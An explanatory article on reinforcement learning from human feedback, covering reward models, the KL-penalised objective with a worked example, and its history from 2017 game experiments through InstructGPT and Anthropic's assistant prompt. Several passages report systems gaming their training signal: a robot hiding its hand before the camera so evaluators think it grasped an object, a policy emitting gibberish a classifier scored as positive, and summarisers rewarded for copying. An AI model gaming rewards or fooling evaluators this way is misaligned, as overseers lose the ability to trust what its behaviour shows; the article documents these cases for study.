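# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a final fine-tuning stage for language models

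## Language models, supervised fine-tuning and learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare several answers to the same prompt and pick the best one. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to give any answer a numerical score. The language model then trains on its own answers, so that high-scoring ones become more likely.

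OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in 2022, made RLHF widely known. RLHF is part of post-training, which is all the training developers do to make a language model useful and well behaved after it has learned to predict text. At the time, RLHF was the final stage and followed a stage in which the model learned to imitate example answers. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one of several components of post-training. According to the online edition, the RLHF Book, reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing power that goes into leading models, and much of that power now goes to training on results that a program can check, such as a correct sum or a passed software test.

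### From predicting text to answering a prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a longer passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if three successive tokens get 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, together they have probability 0.18. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to lower a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to real text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write out this loss in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Training often uses 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*.

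A model with only this training is called a base model. To generate text, a program samples from the model, which means it draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because the draws are random, one prompt can yield many different answers, and RLHF depends on that variety.

A base model continues the text it is given, which may or may not produce an answer. The RLHF Book shows Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continuing the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then carries on with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009. Earlier models could miss the request altogether. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) reproduces a case in which an early GPT model, asked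 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, responded with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a reasonable prediction, since one such request may well follow another on the web, but it is useless as a reply. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a webpage is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

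Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest remedy. Developers collect prompts with good answers, often written by people, and continue training the base model on them with the same next-token loss. Jurafsky and Martin write that this costs a small fraction of the original training and that instruction datasets typically contain thousands of examples, although some public collections contain millions. Afterwards the model responds to questions with answers. Tülu 3 405B, which went through SFT and further post-training, completes the same line about 2006 with two sentences on Bush and his terms of office, then stops.

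### Why comparisons, and how they become a score

SFT needs someone with the skill to write each good answer. Choosing between two finished answers takes only an opinion about which is better, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that people hold such opinions about many things they could not produce themselves. A reader who has never written a sonnet can still say which of two is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, likewise describe relative judgments as often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Liu and colleagues add that tone, politeness and creativity are hard to define through the single "correct" answer that SFT requires.

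In early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to score answers with absolute numbers, but found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. In their tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores. Rankings can also provide many comparisons at once, since a person who ranks four answers has implicitly compared six pairs.

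Easier does not mean unanimous. When the researchers on Ziegler's team themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. A model of such data therefore has to predict how likely a preference is. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score, or reward, r, and that only the gap between two rewards matters:

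P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The reward gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that a person prefers A. A gap of 0 means even odds. A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.72 to 1, or a 73% chance that the person prefers A. That chance rises to 88% at a gap of 2 and 95% at a gap of 3.

Nobody observes these rewards, so a reward model has to infer them. Developers usually take an existing language model, often the one that has just been through SFT, remove the final layer that produces token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. For each recorded comparison the loss is

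loss = −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser))

Suppose the reward model scores response A one point above response B. If a person also prefers A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the person prefers B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a push 2.7 times as strong. When 73 people in 100 prefer A, the pushes in each direction cancel at a gap of about 1, so the model learns graded scores from choices between two responses.

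The scale has no natural zero, because adding five points to every answer leaves all the gaps, and so all the predicted preferences, unchanged. As Liu and colleagues put it, comparisons identify only differences in reward. Pooling many people's comparisons loses information in a subtler way. A gap of zero can mean that everyone finds two answers equally good, or that half the labelers (the people who make the comparisons) strongly favour one and half the other. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, accordingly doubt that there is one true human reward for the model to recover.

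### The objective of the last stage

In the last stage, the language model is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Lambert contrasts this stage with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes a series of actions, each of which changes the situation it faces next and may bring its own reward. RLHF usually treats the whole answer as one action. The policy generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends.

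Korbak and colleagues show that if the only goal is to maximize average reward and one answer scores highest, the best policy gives that answer every time and assigns all others zero probability. This happens even when the reward perfectly measures what people want. They grant that there is a case for such a policy, since a user who asks for a summary arguably needs only the best one. But they note that a model that keeps a spread of answers can also indicate how uncertain it is, and that a language model's single most probable output is often poor.

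So developers subtract a penalty for change. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, which is normally the model after SFT, and maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Here it is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the answers that the policy gives. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. A larger β penalizes the policy more for moving away from the reference model.

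Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for penalizing divergence from the reference model. The penalty preserves variety, and it keeps the policy from producing kinds of text that the reward model wasn't trained on and can't score reliably. In their experiments on writing style, labelers judged only style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

This objective has an exact solution, which is rare luck in machine learning. For a given prompt, the best possible policy is

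optimal probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of the products over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its old probability as a starting weight, and the reward scales that weight up or down. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

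### Three answers, worked through

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so the most likely answer has the lowest score.

With β = 1 the multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(2) ≈ 7.39. Multiplying gives weights of 0.6, 0.815 and 0.739, which add up to 2.154, and dividing each by that sum gives the new probabilities. With β = 0.5 the multipliers become 1, 7.39 and 54.6.

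| | Reward | Reference model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Second answer | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Third answer | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 |
| KL from reference | | 0 | 0.30 | 1.06 |

At β = 1, the best answer's probability more than triples but is still only the second highest, because it started so low. Halving β makes that answer clearly the most likely. It also raises the average reward by about half and more than triples the divergence from the reference model. At β = 10, the policy would barely differ from the reference model, with probabilities of 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12. At β = 0.1, the best answer would have a probability of 99.99%, close to the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe.

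The β = 1 column gives a better total, reward minus divergence penalty, than the alternatives. Leaving the reference model unchanged gives an average reward of 0.5 with no penalty. Always giving the third answer yields a reward of 2 but a divergence penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged. The optimum gives 1.06 − 0.30, or about 0.77 when computed from unrounded values. At the optimum, each answer's reward minus the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its reference probability is also 0.77, so shifting probability from one answer to another cannot increase the total.

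The formula depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so a value of β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Theory is of little help in choosing β, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, and developers choose it by experiment. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a standard spread, then used a β of 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. In other runs they adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a target.

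Developers cannot add up Z for a real prompt because there are too many possible answers. The model that Ziegler and colleagues trained chose from 50,257 tokens, and some of their tasks called for continuations of 24 tokens, which makes about 10^113 possible answers. Developers instead approach the optimum by reinforcement learning. Early systems most often used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeatedly samples answers from the policy and adjusts it according to their scores. On a test task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum and found their policy still well below it after two million sampled continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

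The same mathematics now applies beyond the setting it came from. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same objective and solution for training on human preferences and training on checkable results. The two differ only in where the reward comes from, and the algorithms used in practice for both optimise approximations of the objective.

### The order of the steps, and three constraints

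The standard recipe has three steps: SFT on example answers, then training a reward model on comparisons, then reinforcement learning against that reward model. SFT comes first partly because, according to the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, neither collecting preferences nor reinforcement learning works on a model that cannot follow instructions at a basic level.

Three constraints have shaped how developers use the last step, and each corresponds to part of the formula for the optimum. The first is the quality of the data. The reward comes from comparisons, which Lambert calls a "proxy signal" for preferences that nobody can write down exactly, so the quality of those comparisons limits both the reward and the policy trained on it. The second is the capability of the starting model, which mattered most to people working with open models, whose parameters anyone can download.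 The optimum only reweights answers that the reference model might already write. An answer that it would give one time in a million needs a reward about 14β higher to become as likely as an answer it gives almost every time, and a policy that trains on its own samples will hardly ever generate it. The third is compute. Because Z cannot be computed in practice, the policy has to keep generating new answers throughout training while other models score them. Rafailov and colleagues proposed their own method in 2023 largely to avoid this computation.

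## First experiments with human preferences, 2017 to 2020

Researchers applied RLHF to video games and simulated robots before they applied it to large language models. Reinforcement learning normally relies on a reward that a programmer has written as code. An Atari game supplies a score, and a simulated walking robot can earn points for the distance it covers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on tasks for which nobody knew how to write a reward, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A programmer can approximate such a goal with a simple formula, but training then often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula without doing what the programmer wanted. A system can instead imitate human demonstrations, but these are hard to give for a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's.

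Human judgments avoid both problems, but these systems learned from hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could feasibly watch. The OpenAI and DeepMind researchers therefore asked people to judge a small sample and trained a reward model to score the rest. Others had already learned rewards from human rankings, but on much smaller problems, some with only four degrees of freedom and hand-coded features. The 2017 work applied the idea to deep neural networks.

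### Judging clips of games and robots

Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted in its game or simulation, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward. Software sent a person pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the person could pick either clip, call a tie or click "can't tell". The reward model trained on those choices and supplied the agent with updated predictions.

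Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn choices into rewards, adding up the predicted rewards for every moment in a clip. They corrected the formula by assuming a 10% chance that the person had answered at random. Under the plain formula, mistakes are almost impossible when the gap in reward is large, but people make them at some steady rate even when the choice is obvious. At a gap of 5, the correction lowers the predicted chance of picking the better clip from 99.3% to 94.4%, so a careless click distorts the reward model less.

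Contractors took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair of clips. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match agents trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games each took 5,500 comparisons, or around five hours of human work, and the results were uneven. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores. People rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the agent that learned from them did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the real score. In Q\*bert the agent never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, also count Breakout as a failure. Each of these results with human labels came from a single training run, so small differences between games mean little.

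Tasks with no score were closer to the purpose of the work. A simulated one-legged robot used 900 comparisons to learn to do backflips and land upright, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a reward the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a clumsier backflip. An Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the results don't show how well an outsider could have taught the same behaviours.

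Human judgment was cheap at this scale. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari agent required about $25 of computing and that 5,000 comparisons required about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already close, they expected little benefit from reducing the number of labels further.

In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object fooled the evaluators by moving its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI fixed this case by drawing thick lines in the scene that made depth easier to judge. The general problem remains, because the reward model learns what looks good to the evaluators.

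The other failure occurred when the team gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally forever. Leike and colleagues explain that an agent keeps exploring after the labels stop, so the reward model has to score situations that nobody has judged, and its scores can be too high. The team concluded that people have to keep labelling while the agent trains, and researchers did this in the first experiments on language models.

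### GPT-2 and the style of a passage

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the approach to a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 language model. In their two simpler tasks, labelers read an excerpt from a novel and chose among four possible continuations. They picked the most positive and happy continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. Showing four continuations at a time produced more comparisons for each excerpt the labelers read.

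Training on 5,000 of these choices was enough for labelers to prefer the new model's continuations to the starting model's on 88% of excerpts for happiness and 86% for description. In one excerpt, three characters walk up to a police counter where a constable is studying some papers. The starting model continued with ordinary requests to speak to an officer. In the trained model's continuations, the constable smiled at the visitors, and in one his eyes twinkled as he listened to their tales.

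"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) used human choices between samples to train GPT-2 to continue text in a positive or physically descriptive style. Collecting 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 brought no clear improvement, and neither did continuing to collect them during training. This suggests that GPT-2 already represented these qualities well enough for a small sample to pick them out. For positive text, labelers preferred the model trained on human choices in 77% of cases over one trained to score well on a classifier that distinguished positive from negative Amazon reviews.

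That classifier also provided the reward in a test without a KL penalty. The policy soon stopped writing English. It continued every excerpt with text such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", and the classifier rated its output 99.97% likely to be positive. The classifier had been trained on reviews written by people, not on text like this.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness and got slightly more varied gibberish. That bonus rewards any variety, whereas the KL penalty lowers the score of text that is unlikely under the reference model. If a policy always wrote the same 24 tokens, and the reference model gave each one a probability of one in a million, the divergence would be about 332. With β at 0.1, the penalty would be about 33, well above the reward of about 8 that the gibberish earned.

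### Summaries that copied their source

Summarisation was harder, and its results were much more ambiguous. The team used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, along with Reddit posts whose authors had added a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). This time the main models needed 60,000 labels each. Labelers preferred the resulting summaries to untuned GPT-2's on 96% of Reddit posts and 91% of news articles, and to human-written ones on 96% of posts and 84% of articles. The comparison with human-written summaries worried the researchers.

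The model had mostly learned to copy. It skipped greetings and other uninformative openings, then copied whole sentences from the text. The team had also trained one version with SFT on the human summaries and another with SFT followed by reinforcement learning, so the experiment was also an early test of applying SFT first. The table combines results from Ziegler and colleagues with copying rates derived from OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). Each cell gives the figure for TL;DR first, then the one for CNN/Daily Mail. ROUGE measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with the human-written reference.

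| Training | Sentences copied whole | Accurate summaries out of 30 | Average ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned GPT-2) | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 | 10.6 / 20.6 |
| SFT only | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 | 11.9 / 31.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 | 11.2 / 28.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 | 12.5 / 31.6 |

Starting reinforcement learning from the SFT model nearly eliminated copying on Reddit posts and cut it by more than two thirds on news. This is expected from the formula for the optimal policy, since the SFT model itself seldom copied. The model trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning also had the best ROUGE scores of the four. But labelers preferred the model trained without SFT, by 80% to 20% on Reddit posts and 74% to 26% on news.

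Labelers had good reason to prefer copied text, as the accuracy column shows. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning paraphrased badly, often swapping names or combining several sentences into a false one. A sentence copied whole from a post is usually still true in the summary. Under their instructions, labelers had to mark down information that wasn't in the source but had no reason to mark down copying. Untuned GPT-2 already copied now and then, and those summaries were accurate, so training on human preferences reinforced copying.

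However, accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. Labelers also preferred a summary made of the text's first three sentences to the human-written one on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of articles. The researchers disagreed, finding the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI suspected that labelers in a hurry were following the shortcut "if the summary copies, then select it."

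Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used more carefully trained labelers and found that the shortcut explained only part of the preference for copying. On news, the new labelers still preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. The researchers reviewed 143 of these comparisons and closely examined the 20 where labelers had favoured copying most strongly. In 13 of them the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information absent from the article. The human summaries were highlights from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. On Reddit posts, the new labelers rated copying poorly. Better labelling probably explains part of that reversal, but the team had also filtered out many weak human summaries, so copied text was being compared with better ones.

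The 2019 experiment gave mixed evidence for following SFT with reinforcement learning. The second stage improved on SFT in the labelers' judgment, based on an indirect comparison. The three-sentence summary beat the SFT model on 97% of Reddit posts but beat the combined model on only 75%. On news the difference was slight, 89% against 85%. Reinforcement learning did little to make the paraphrases accurate, with only three more correct summaries out of 30 on Reddit and one more on news. A model with 774 million parameters may have produced too few accurate paraphrases for training to select. The comparisons were also noisy, and on Reddit posts the model trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000.

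### From continuous labelling to batches

For the main summarisation models, people labelled samples throughout training. OpenAI trained the reward model once before policy training began and 19 more times as new labels arrived. Most labels were scheduled early, with three quarters of those left to collect after the first reward model training due by the halfway point of policy training. Policy training paused whenever the labellers fell behind. OpenAI reports a typical delay of about 30 minutes between generating a sample and receiving its label.

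Collecting labels throughout training produced better summaries than collecting them all in advance from untuned GPT-2. With 60,000 labels each, labelers preferred the continuously updated version on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. The other version probably did worse for the same reason that the Pong experiment produced endless rallies. Late in training, the policy writes very differently from the model whose text people judged, so the reward model has to score answers unlike any it has learned from.

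Continuous labelling also made the project hard to run. Ziegler and colleagues had to connect label collection, reward modelling and policy training in one system, where a bug in any part broke the whole run and no part was easy to study alone. Quality control suffered most, because by the time the labelling company, Scale AI, identified a careless worker, that person's choices might already have shaped the reward model. The researchers often discovered a decline in quality only after training had finished. They came to believe that data quality was the factor limiting their results, and that continuous labelling lowered that quality.

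The 64% result is also weaker evidence for continuous labelling than it seems. The team had expected to need fast labels, so it collected the advance labels through the same rushed system. The experiment therefore compared fresh samples with stale ones without testing whether slower, more careful labelling would have helped.

As a compromise, they proposed working in batches. Developers would collect labels on the current policy's answers, train a reward model, freeze it and train the policy against it, then collect another batch from the new policy. Each round of labeling could take days, leaving time to check the work and replace poor labelers. The reward model would still be trained on answers from newer policies, but less often.

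Stiennon and colleagues loosely followed this plan. They trained four successive generations of reward models, each on all the comparisons collected so far, and the total grew from about 11,000 to 42,000, then 47,000 and finally 65,000. They decided which models to sample from as they went along. By their count, fewer than a quarter of the final comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Most compared two summaries from SFT models, or one such summary with a human reference. Good results evidently did not require labels on the current policy's outputs at every step.

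Slower collection also let the researchers work closely with the labelers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company paid about 80 contractors by the hour, so they had less reason to rush. The researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room and held video calls with them. Before comparing two summaries, labelers wrote down what they understood from each one without having seen the original post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read it would miss. By the end, labelers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

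### Better summaries of Reddit posts

In the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues also started every reinforcement learning policy from an SFT model. They used larger models in the style of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They filtered about three million Reddit posts down to 123,169, keeping only those with a human summary of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of these posts were about relationships.

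The models first learned to imitate the human summaries through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The reward model and the policy both started as copies of the SFT model. PPO then trained the policy on a million of its own summaries, with β set to 0.05 and the SFT model as the reference. The team released its 64,832 comparisons.

Labelers chose between each model's summary and the one the Reddit author had written, so a win rate of 50% would mean the model had matched the human. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback won 61% of the time, while a model ten times its size, trained with SFT alone, won 43%. The larger feedback model won about 70%. Labelers also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality. They gave a 7 to 45% of the larger feedback model's summaries, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the human summaries.

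SFT was at a disadvantage because it trains a model to write like the Reddit authors. Raters would prefer a perfect imitation to the original summaries only 50% of the time, and a larger model only imitates them more closely. Human comparisons indicate which summaries are better than the typical human one, so a policy trained on them can learn to write better summaries than its examples.

Some of the gain came from length. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies' summaries grew towards the 48-token limit. To estimate the effect, the team fitted a logistic regression that predicted the preferred summary from which two models had written the pair and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. This logarithm is zero when the lengths are equal, so setting that term to zero gives an estimate of the preference at equal length. OpenAI reports that this adjustment lowered the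 6.7-billion-parameter model's score from 70% to 65%. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over the SFT model of the same size.

The improvement also carried over to news articles, although neither the comparisons nor the fine-tuning had included any. Labelers gave the larger feedback model's summaries an average of 5.25 out of 7, against 4.41 for the SFT model trained on the same Reddit posts. A model trained with SFT on news summaries scored 5.40, but its summaries were about 70% longer. Using the article's first three sentences as the summary scored higher than all three models, at 6.23.

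Stiennon and colleagues also tried a method that needs no further training of the policy, in which the SFT model writes N summaries and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. At the same average reward, labelers judged the results about as good as PPO's. This method also stays closer to the SFT model. Its divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or 5.2 for the best of 512, while the final 1.3-billion-parameter PPO policy had a divergence of 18. So the learned reward seems to have mattered more than the algorithm that optimised it. PPO's practical advantage is that the trained policy needs to write only one summary per post. With either method, optimising the reward too far led to worse summaries.

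Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and reinforcement learning for the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). Three years earlier, training an Atari agent had taken about one GPU-day.

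The SFT models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free, while the feedback models learned from both those summaries and the paid labelling. A fairer test would have trained the SFT models on good summaries written by skilled people paid for the same number of hours. Stiennon and colleagues considered this but found it too expensive, so their result doesn't show whether a developer with a fixed budget should buy comparisons or better examples.

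## The three-step recipe for general assistants, 2021 and 2022

Summarising Reddit posts is a narrow task, and OpenAI's customers used GPT-3 for many others. They did so through the company's API, an interface that lets outside software send text to a model and receive its reply. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers sort these customers' prompts by purpose. About 46% were requests for new text such as a story, 12% were open questions, 11% were requests for ideas and only 4% were requests for a summary. The team applied the summarisation method to the full range of prompts and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

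### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

GPT-3's users seldom typed plain instructions, so OpenAI had few suitable prompts at first. Labelers wrote the first ones, basing some on uses people described when they joined the API's waiting list. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on labelers' example answers, known as demonstrations, and offered it on the Playground, a web page for trying out models. Most later prompts came from there. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from any one user and tested only on prompts from customers whose data it had left out of training.

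OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write the demonstrations and rank the models' answers. It chose them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they recognised and handled sensitive prompts.

| Step | Training prompts | What labelers did | What the step produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 | Wrote a good answer | SFT model |
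| Reward modelling | 33,000 | Ranked 4 to 9 answers | Reward model with 6 billion parameters |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | Nothing | Final policy |

The team trained the SFT models on the demonstrations for 16 passes. The models began overfitting after the first pass, meaning they got worse at predicting unseen demonstrations. Yet labelers preferred the models that had trained for longer, and the reward model also gave them higher scores, so the team used the reward model's score to choose which SFT model to keep.

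Each of the 33,000 prompts had 4 to 9 ranked answers, which make 6 to 36 pairs, so the full set would contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. But these pairs overlap, since each answer in a set of nine appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They fixed this by putting every pair from a prompt into the same training step and averaging the loss over them. This also took less computation, because the model ran once for each of the nine answers rather than separately for all 36 pairs.

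Even the 175-billion-parameter policy was trained with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. The team used the smaller model because it saved computing power and because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was sometimes unstable. Reward has no natural zero, so the team shifted the scores to give the labelers' demonstrations an average of 0.

PPO then trained the SFT model to raise these scores on customers' prompts, with the usual KL penalty. Developers can repeat the last two steps, collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, but most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from SFT models, as they had in the summarisation project.

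### What labelers preferred

The main test was how often labelers preferred a model's answers to those of the largest SFT model. GPT-3 did worst, followed by GPT-3 with a few examples in front of the prompt to show it how to follow instructions, then SFT, and PPO did best. The prompted GPT-3 was a reasonably serious baseline, because two researchers had each spent an hour looking for good examples and the team used the set that earned the highest reward.

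Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 prompted with examples 71% of the time. They also preferred outputs from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with or without examples in the prompt.

Those figures combine the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning. InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons with the largest SFT model, which corresponds to a reward gap of one point in the Bradley–Terry formula. The last stage therefore made a substantial difference beyond SFT, although it also used rankings on 33,000 prompts that the SFT model had not learned from.

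Existing public datasets were a poor substitute for this labelling. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, using about a million examples from each. Both collections consist of academic language tasks with instructions added. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79%. Academic collections tend to contain tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. These two kinds of task made up about 18% of customers' requests, and open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

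InstructGPT could also explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, which an early GPT model had failed to do when asked. According to Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), its explanation was that people had gone to the Moon and sent back pictures for everyone to see.

InstructGPT also made up fewer facts. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarisation, GPT-3 added other information 41% of the time, compared with 21% for InstructGPT. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. It had no such advantage without that request, and it produced far more toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for it. On two tests of social bias, InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3.

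Some new faults probably came from the labeling. When a prompt asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. The model also accepted false premises. When a prompt asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. The team thought that the training prompts contained too few such trick questions.

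### The alignment tax and its remedy

Training on customers' prompts made the models worse at some other tasks, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. After PPO, scores fell below GPT-3's on several public tests, including SQuAD and DROP (answering questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene), and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues worried that if alignment made models less capable, developers would have a reason to use unaligned ones.

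Their remedy was to keep some of GPT-3's original training going alongside PPO. The policy then maximised

average (reward − β × log(policy probability / SFT probability)) + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

The first part is the usual reward with its KL penalty. The second is the ordinary next-token objective on the kind of text used to pretrain GPT-3, weighted by γ. The team called this version PPO-ptx, and the name InstructGPT normally refers to it.

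The extra term reduced the drops in performance on every test and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, with little effect on labelers' preferences. The models still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

Increasing the KL penalty coefficient, β, worked much worse than mixing in pretraining text. As β rose, the reward fell considerably, and the scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. Using GPT-3 instead of the SFT model as the reference model gave similar results. The larger penalty probably worked worse because it applies only to the policy's answers to customers' prompts. It discourages the changes that labelers wanted in those answers and does little to preserve abilities that those prompts don't require. The pretraining text directly exercises a much wider range of abilities.

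### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

Contractors judged the answers, guessing what the customers who typed the prompts had wanted. Most of the contractors were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and usually only one of them labelled each comparison. They followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and asked the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The customers were a particular group too. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards the employees' networks. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe their result as alignment to a specific group of people, and do not claim that it was the right group.

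Other contractors from the same suppliers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also split the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. These models predicted the choices of the remaining group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. The preferences were not limited to the original contractors, but both tests used much the same workforce.

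The instructions also covered conflicts between aims. During training, labelers were to put helpfulness to the user first, even if the request was potentially harmful. In the final evaluation, they were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers said they really cared about. The researchers left resolving the conflict to later work. In their view, perhaps the models' greatest limitation was that they usually followed an instruction even when doing so could cause harm.

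### Anthropic's version without written demonstrations

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI company, were working on the same conflict. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant tries to do what the user asks, and asks for details when it needs them. An honest one gives accurate information and admits what it doesn't know. A harmless one avoids offensive language and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts. Ouyang and colleagues borrowed these terms for their own evaluation.

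Askell and colleagues wrote a single prompt of about 4,600 words instead of collecting thousands of demonstrations. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations between a person and a polite, accurate assistant. Given this text before a user's question, a base model tends to continue in the same manner. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, but the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour.

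A long prompt takes up space and computing power every time the model answers. Fine-tuning on the prompt's text would avoid this but would teach the model something slightly different. The researchers illustrated the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model given the list as a prompt predicts 64 next, while fine-tuning on the list teaches the model that such lists are common but doesn't make it likely to begin with 64.

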